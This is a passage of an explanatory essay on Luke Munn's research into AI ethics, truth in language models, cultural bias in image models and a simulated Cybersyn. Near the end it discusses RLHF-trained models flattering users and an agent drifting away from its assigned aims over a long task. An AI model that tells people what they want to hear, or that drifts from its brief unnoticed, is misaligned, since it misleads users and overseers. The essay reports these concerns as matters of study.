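Lundgren replied that Munn was "knocking on open doors", since many guidelines already contain these proposals. Transparency appears in 73 of the 84 guidelines in one survey, and the Montreal Declaration calls for an end to relationships of domination. Munn's complaint was about what companies do, which the survey count doesn't measure. The count is still awkward for him, because he can't recommend transparency as useful and also call it meaningless whenever it appears on a list. Lundgren's evidence is also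 selective, since most of the quoted requirements come from a single, unusually detailed set.

The two approaches can also work together. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) answers Munn with a framework built on four principles from medical ethics. The framework allows for what Munn calls "gruntwork", such as checking a dataset's origin and quality.

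Munn was milder in an interview that Hendrix (2022) published as *Contemplating the "Uselessness" of AI Ethics*. Mark Hansen, a professor at Columbia Journalism School, asked whether it was fruitless for the ACM to have a code of ethics. Munn said it was not, and called a code "good as a starting point". He wanted each profession to agree on what its terms mean in practice. For engineers, transparency might mean showing users how a system makes decisions. He also wanted legislators to impose fines, because people "do what they can get away with".

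This is close to the position Lundgren later defended in print. The main difference is that Munn thought it arrogant to write one set of ethics for the whole world, and preferred communities to develop their own. That December Munn discussed the paper with Erich Prem of the University of Vienna. According to TU Wien's *The Uselessness of AI Ethics* (2022), the announced subject was how to move from principles to practice, and whether new tools would be enough.

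### The five tests

Munn had already begun to work on locally grounded ethics. *The five tests* (Munn, 2023) applies Hirini Moko Mead's framework to AI. Mead, a Māori anthropologist and leader, designed it for new issues that Māori tradition does not explicitly cover, such as genetic engineering. It helps people reach a Māori position, though not the only possible one.

The framework begins with *tapu*, the sacred or restricted state of certain people, places and things. The dead are highly tapu and set apart, but facial recognition databases store their images alongside those of the living. Munn suggests that developers and Māori experts record what is tapu and when. Tapu can be temporary. For example, a place where someone drowns remains tapu until a ceremony lifts it.

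The test of *mauri*, or life force, asks whether a technology would strengthen or damage the life of people and their environment. Munn borrows a scoring method from water quality assessment, with ratings from −2 to +2. In one case the weights were 40% for the ecosystem, 30% for the *hapū* (subtribe), 20% for the community and 10% for the *whānau* (family). With those weights, an AI system that scored −2 for the ecosystem because of its electricity and water use, and +1 for everything else, would total −0.2, so its social benefits would not make up for the environmental damage.

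If a technology may have breached tapu or mauri, *take-utu-ea* is a way to work out how to put things right. *Take* is the breach, *utu* the agreed response and *ea* the resolution. In Mead's example, a drug company that failed to warn patients of side effects takes responsibility and compensates them. An AI company might pay compensation, remove training data or rewrite its code.

The test of precedent looks for guidance in history and traditional stories. In one story, Tāne climbs through the heavens to fetch three baskets of knowledge. The Māori technology ethicist Karaitiana Taiuru compares data to such a basket, a source of power that Māori should not leave to others. Munn's modern example is Te Hiku Media, a small Māori non-profit that refused to sell its annotated language recordings to an American technology company.

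When these tests do not settle a question, the principles test adds five more values: kinship, care for others, *mana* (a person's standing), *noa* (the ordinary state something new can reach once people accept it) and *tika* (what is right). Munn asks, for example, whether an app connects people with their extended family and whether it encourages hostility between racial or cultural groups.

Munn's objections to other principles also apply to some of these. Tika is as open to interpretation as "beneficence". Tapu is less so, because Māori communities have experts and long-established practices that can settle what it requires in a particular case. The framework is less successful at avoiding the influence of a company's culture. Munn suggests that a company could begin with a workshop on indigenous values and weight the tests by their importance to the developer and the users, which leaves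 the company in charge of the process.

Take-utu-ea includes a remedy for harm, but Munn doubts that companies will provide one voluntarily and again calls for "hard law". Lundgren's defence of guidelines has the same structure, with broad values, more specific requirements and outside enforcement. Munn thinks the most serious danger is co-option, in which governments and companies repeat Māori values for prestige without committing to them. He answers that organisations should also reflect on their own power, but a company that wanted only the prestige could skip this reflection.

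## How language models produce truth and culture

Munn doubted that AI developers could turn a disputed idea such as fairness into something a system can carry out. Truth is another disputed idea, and it became a practical problem when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A week later, the programming site Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT's answers because they were often wrong but looked right and were easy to produce. Munn began to study how developers build a version of truth into a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to predict and generate text. In later papers, he studied how they build in a version of culture.

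Munn co-wrote most of this work. Liam Magee, a media scholar, worked at the Western Sydney institute where Munn earned a doctorate, and later moved to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. He, Munn and Tsvetelina Hristova published "Clouded data", an article on privacy and encryption, in 2019. Vanicka Arora is a lecturer in heritage at the University of Stirling in Scotland.

### Four theories of truth in one model

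In *Truth machines*, Munn, Magee and Arora (2023) examined InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model closely related to ChatGPT. They used OpenAI's technical documents, online commentary and their own tests, and compared the model's development with four classical theories of truth. Depending on the theory, a claim is true if people agree on it (consensus), if it matches reality (correspondence), if it fits into a wider system of truths (coherence) or if it is useful (pragmatic).

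OpenAI first trained InstructGPT on text from the internet, including Reddit posts and pages that Reddit users had linked to. A model that learns to predict this text tends to repeat whatever people write most often, and Munn and colleagues identify this with consensus. In November 2022 they asked InstructGPT what colour the black box on a plane is, and it answered black, though black boxes are usually bright orange. Munn and colleagues also see coherence in the model's output, because it favours words that fit what came before. After the premises that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man, it gave "mortal" a probability of 99.12%.

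OpenAI then used prompts from real customers. Early customers had to join a waiting list and, for heavier use, pay by credit card, so Munn and colleagues expected most of them to be developers, hobbyists and entrepreneurs. Serving these customers well is a pragmatic aim.

OpenAI then used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model towards the answers human raters prefer. Forty English-speaking workers compared sample answers, and OpenAI told them to look for helpful, truthful and harmless ones. In RLHF, a second model learns to score answers to predict the workers' choices. If answers A and B have scores *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a worker prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)). The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores.

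Suppose 24 of the 40 workers prefer answer A and 16 prefer answer B. A gap of about 0.4 between the scores for A and B correctly represents this 60% preference. But a language model trained to get the highest score will tend to give A nearly every time, so its output will rarely reflect the view of the other 16. Munn and colleagues object to this kind of smoothing because they think disagreement is essential to knowledge.

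The workers' judgments also involve the other theories of truth. Workers rely on correspondence when they use their knowledge that objects fall and unicorns are imaginary, and on coherence when they know little about antelopes but reason that they eat and breathe. Munn and colleagues also thought it "highly likely" that OpenAI used low-paid Kenyan workers for this task, as it had for a filter against toxic text. They inferred this because OpenAI had not disclosed precise details of the 40 workers.

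The last stage is deployment, when companies filter the model's answers or train it further for jobs such as legal advice. A copywriter may treat its output as a rough draft, while a researcher may rely on it as a finished summary. Munn and colleagues do not match this stage to one theory, but the pragmatic theory fits best, because the standard the output must meet depends on how it is used.

In "Truth Machines", Munn and his co-authors conclude that OpenAI put truth into practice by combining theories that philosophers treat as rivals, and that the company could adjust the mixture to suit its customers and its profits. They add a fifth theory, social construction, which holds that communities and institutions make truth, and that powerful ones have more influence over it.

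The account of who shapes the answers is convincing, but the comparison with philosophical theories of truth is loose. Those theories are about what makes a claim true, and the frequency of a claim online only explains why a model repeats it. For example, an aircraft's black box is orange, and it would still be orange if the whole internet called it black.

Munn and his co-authors worry about human feedback, and one of their examples supports that worry in a way they did not intend. They asked InstructGPT what could be concluded about a vaccine if 70% of the people who caught a disease were vaccinated. The model answered that the vaccine is effective, while they thought a careful person would infer that it is ineffective. Neither conclusion follows without knowing what share of the whole population was vaccinated. In a town of 1,000 people, 900 of them vaccinated, there might be 100 cases,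 70 of them among the vaccinated. About 8% of vaccinated people would have fallen ill, against 30% of the rest. Raters who reasoned as Munn and his co-authors did would have rewarded a wrong answer.

### Two plus two, and Fermat's Last Theorem

Munn and colleagues also prompted GPT-3 and InstructGPT models of every available size with "Two plus two equals", 100 times each, and allowed one word in reply. Larger models were wrong more often, in up to a quarter of replies. They attribute this to George Orwell's novel *1984*, in which the ruling party can make people believe that two and two make five. Larger models had apparently learned Orwell's line as well as the correct sum. Answers to "one plus one" and "three plus three" varied much less, which supports this explanation.

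RLHF removed the error in all but one model. ChatGPT never made it in a few informal trials, yet it still answered "five" when asked what the party in the novel had announced. Human feedback had therefore helped the model keep arithmetic separate from a famous quotation, as well as making its answers agreeable.

Munn and colleagues asked GPT-4, in its June 2023 release, to prove that 2 + 2 = 4. It wrote each 2 as 1 + 1, removed the brackets and arrived at 1 + 1 + 1 + 1, which is 4 by definition. They wrote that the model did not carry out these steps, and imagined a deceiving devil using equally convincing steps to reach 5. Their next test counts against this, because when GPT-4 was asked to play the devil, it kept to 4 in ordinary arithmetic and openly defined a new operation, "devil's addition", that adds an extra 1.

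In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for any whole number *n* greater than 2. According to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026), dozens of AI agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher. A proof checker accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or earlier results, so convincing prose cannot get a false step through. Mathematicians had published a proof in the 1990s, but the agents had no complete checked version to copy.

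Other limits described in *Truth machines* also disappeared quickly. Munn and colleagues wrote that models had no procedure for verifying claims, but agents can now use a proof checker to do this. ChatGPT gave the right colour for the black box in January 2023, two months after InstructGPT got it wrong.

The argument about who decides what counts as true does not depend on any of these limits. People chose the axioms and definitions behind the Fermat proof, and mathematicians broadly accept them. No comparable checker exists for questions such as who was to blame for a war or whether a welfare rule is fair. The choice of texts, raters and instructions still matters for those questions, however well a model reasons.

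### Two remedies and a Greek word

OpenAI said in 2022 that false answers were hard to fix because there was "currently" no source of truth to train against. Munn and colleagues thought it naive to expect that a single source could ever determine what is true. They preferred to involve more people and more criticism in producing answers. For example, one model could produce claims and another could be used to expose false ones, or people and software could check facts together.

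A social account of truth, taken too far, could excuse any conspiracy theory with enough followers. Munn and his co-authors therefore also wanted developers to test claims against reality, even though people's understanding of it is imperfect. One approach they cite places a model in a virtual world, where it can explore and learn from its mistakes. Another searches a model's internal activity for a pattern that gives a statement and its negation opposite truth values. This consistency is not enough to establish truth, because a system that swapped every "true" and "false" would be just as consistent. A proof checker is a much stricter test, but it works only where people can state the rules completely.

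*Truth machines* ends by discussing the philosopher Michel Foucault's lectures on *parrhesia*, an ancient Greek term for speaking freely. In the ideal case, a person of lower rank told a powerful listener an unwelcome truth and risked punishment. A chatbot takes no such risk, and its developer wants it to please customers. Munn and colleagues use the comparison to shift attention from the answer to who is speaking, who is listening and what each can expect.

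The authors advise that a hospital should tolerate far fewer errors than an advertising agency, and should decide when a model has to defer to another authority. Most organisations cannot retrain a model, but they can set rules like these. The authors warn that models will otherwise tell people what those people, or a company, want to hear. They did not measure this, but RLHF gives a reason to expect it, because raters who prefer flattering answers score them higher.

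### Taking an image model apart

Munn, Magee and Arora also developed a method that other people could use to investigate image generators. In *Unmaking AI Imagemaking* (2023), they applied it to Stable Diffusion, a model that users can download and modify. The method involves "unmaking" the ecosystem of companies and communities around a model, the data the model learned from, and its output.

To examine the output, they asked the model for a portrait of a lawyer and a picture of a nurse. The lawyers all appeared to be men, and most were white, although a newer version of the model included several men of colour. The nurses were all young, conventionally beautiful women, and most were white.

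The other two parts of the method suggest where such pictures come from and who is responsible for them. Stable Diffusion's training data came from a collection of five billion captioned web images, with mostly Western, English-language descriptions. Later training used images that software had rated as attractive, which may partly explain the nurses' looks. The prompts may also have contributed, since one asked for "professional photography". A German university group, a non-profit and the company Stability AI developed the model together and released it openly. Munn and colleagues argue that this openness lets the company distance itself from what people make with the model.

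The authors accept that a handful of pictures cannot establish how often a model produces a stereotype, and they cite a study of more than 96,000 images in which three models over-represented whiteness and masculinity. *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic* (2024), a commentary on the wider field, makes the related objection that critics often judge generative AI as a whole from a few prompts, which becomes less effective as models improve. This objection applies to the images of lawyers and nurses, whom a newer model might depict differently, more than to the questions about data and ownership. Researchers still have to answer those questions again for each model.

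Munn, Magee and colleagues published the framework in *Unmaking AI* (2025), in the journal *Critical AI*, with Awais Hameed Khan as a fourth author. Munn and Khan produced the *Unmaking AI Design Cards* that same year. Munn and Leah Henrickson had already written a framework for investigating language models, "Tell me a story" (2024).

### A mosque and a list of 500,000 terms

*(Re)framing built heritage through the machinic gaze* (Arora, Magee and Munn, 2024) examines how image models depict historic buildings, and Arora's knowledge of heritage is central to the study. The three researchers chose one photograph of each of five endangered UNESCO World Heritage sites. They made two prompts per site, one from UNESCO's expert description and one from captions and labels that software had extracted from the photograph. Three image generators each produced four pictures per prompt, 120 in all.

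The software captioned the mosque of Djenné in Mali "a large sand castle with people walking in front of it". Most of the pictures generated from this caption showed something like a Disney castle, with tourists in place of local people. Stable Diffusion produced only generic mud-brick buildings from UNESCO's description of the mosque.

Arora and colleagues call this way of seeing the "machinic gaze". It reproduces the habits of tourists, such as very bright colours, and of experts, such as the muted look of an archaeological survey. It also makes strange mistakes, which the researchers value because they reveal what viewers expect a heritage site to look like. They attribute the sandcastle to there being relatively few labelled pictures of Djenné in the training data, which is plausible, but they did not examine the data. The castles are also weaker evidence about the image generators than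 they seem, because the prompt asked for a castle.

In *Culture machine*, Munn and Badri (2025) studied an earlier step, the choice of training data. Munn wrote the article with Adarsh Badri, also at the University of Queensland, and it appeared in a 2026 issue of *New Media & Society*. CLIP models learn to match pictures with words. OpenAI trained the first CLIP model on 400 million pairs of images and texts, but outsiders do not know exactly which pairs it used. For its own version, MetaCLIP, Meta published a list of 500,000 terms and used it to select a balanced set of pairs.

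Munn and Badri read through the list by hand and made some simple counts. It includes 1,585 films and 1,320 television series. About 4,000 entries are events with a year attached, many of them sports competitions or acts of violence. More than 300 entries contain the word "history", including ones on pizza and Facebook, but only one of these, on the Peloponnesian War, also contains "war". Software found more than 110 languages in the first 100,000 entries, though nearly two-thirds of those entries were in English.

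The language count is rough. The authors sorted the list alphabetically, and if they then took the first 100,000 entries, the sample would contain too many titles that begin with a number and too few in other scripts. The list also does not show which pictures Meta matched to each term.

Munn and Badri's main argument concerns two ways of organising knowledge, the list and the "latent space". A term is either on a list or not. After training, however, the model represents pictures and phrases as points in an abstract space, where similar things lie close together. The Cuban missile crisis may be near other Cold War events and also fairly near Cuban jazz. Munn and Badri argue that the list and the space together give such models the power to define culture without users noticing. They point out that this version of culture leaves out oral tradition and personal relationships. They analysed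 only the list, so their account of the latent space is conceptual.

### A socialist plan drifts towards the market

The most experimental of these papers, *Other Worlds* (Munn and Magee, 2024), concerns Cybersyn, a project to coordinate Chile's nationalised industries by computer. President Salvador Allende's government ran the project with the British cyberneticist Stafford Beer from 1971 until the military coup of 1973. Munn and Magee trained small language models to imitate the two men, using a book-length interview with Allende and more than 3,000 paragraphs by Beer. When asked about computers today, the Beer model described an organisation "based on information rather than authority". Munn and Magee treat such replies as prompts for their own thinking.

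They then simulated a history in which Cybersyn had survived. One AI agent generated world events from 1973 onwards, using World Bank data. A second agent played Cybersyn and proposed policies in five-year plans. The first agent then predicted the results according to orthodox economics.

The plans gradually became less socialist. In the early 1980s they included a higher minimum wage and decentralised decision-making, but by 2003–2008 they favoured ecotourism and public-private partnerships. In the final period, 2018–2023, they no longer included coordinating the economy through decentralised units of production, and the agent proposed a national e-commerce platform. Munn and Magee ran the simulation several times with similar results.

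They hypothesize that market-friendly economics dominates the training data, leaving the model little socialist material to draw on. The simulation's design could also explain the result. The agent that judged each policy had instructions to think like an orthodox economist, and it described a world in which markets had spread. The Cybersyn agent also ran on a small model, which may have lost track of its original aims over a long exercise. Repeating the simulation with a socialist judge and a larger model would help separate these causes. The authors valued the exercise for its "inspirability", meaning its power to help people imagine other systems, and were not trying to show that a planned economy would work.

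### Whose values a model learns

InstructGPT learned from the preferences of 40 people working under a company's instructions. Developers often describe RLHF as a way to align a model with human values, but that description is too broad for preferences gathered this way. A larger and more varied group would help, but its members would disagree more, and somebody would have to decide how to combine their answers. Munn and colleagues offer no rule for this.

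Changing the raters would not be enough, because some values enter the model earlier. If Meta's list leaves out a tradition, the model may be trained on few examples of it, and raters can only choose among the answers the model can give.

Each community could train a model on its own values, in line with Munn's view that communities should develop their own ethics. But in *Truth machines*, Munn and colleagues criticise customisable models because a company that lets customers choose the views they hear can avoid responsibility for what is true. The two positions are compatible only if developers separate questions of fact from questions on which communities may reasonably differ. *Truth machines* makes that boundary harder to draw because it treats truth as partly a social product, but its demand that developers test claims against reality gives them a place to start.

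Even well-chosen values may not last through a long task. The Cybersyn agent began with a socialist brief and ended up recommending e-commerce, though nobody had told it to change its aims. Whatever the cause, a developer who checked only the first plan would have missed most of the drift.
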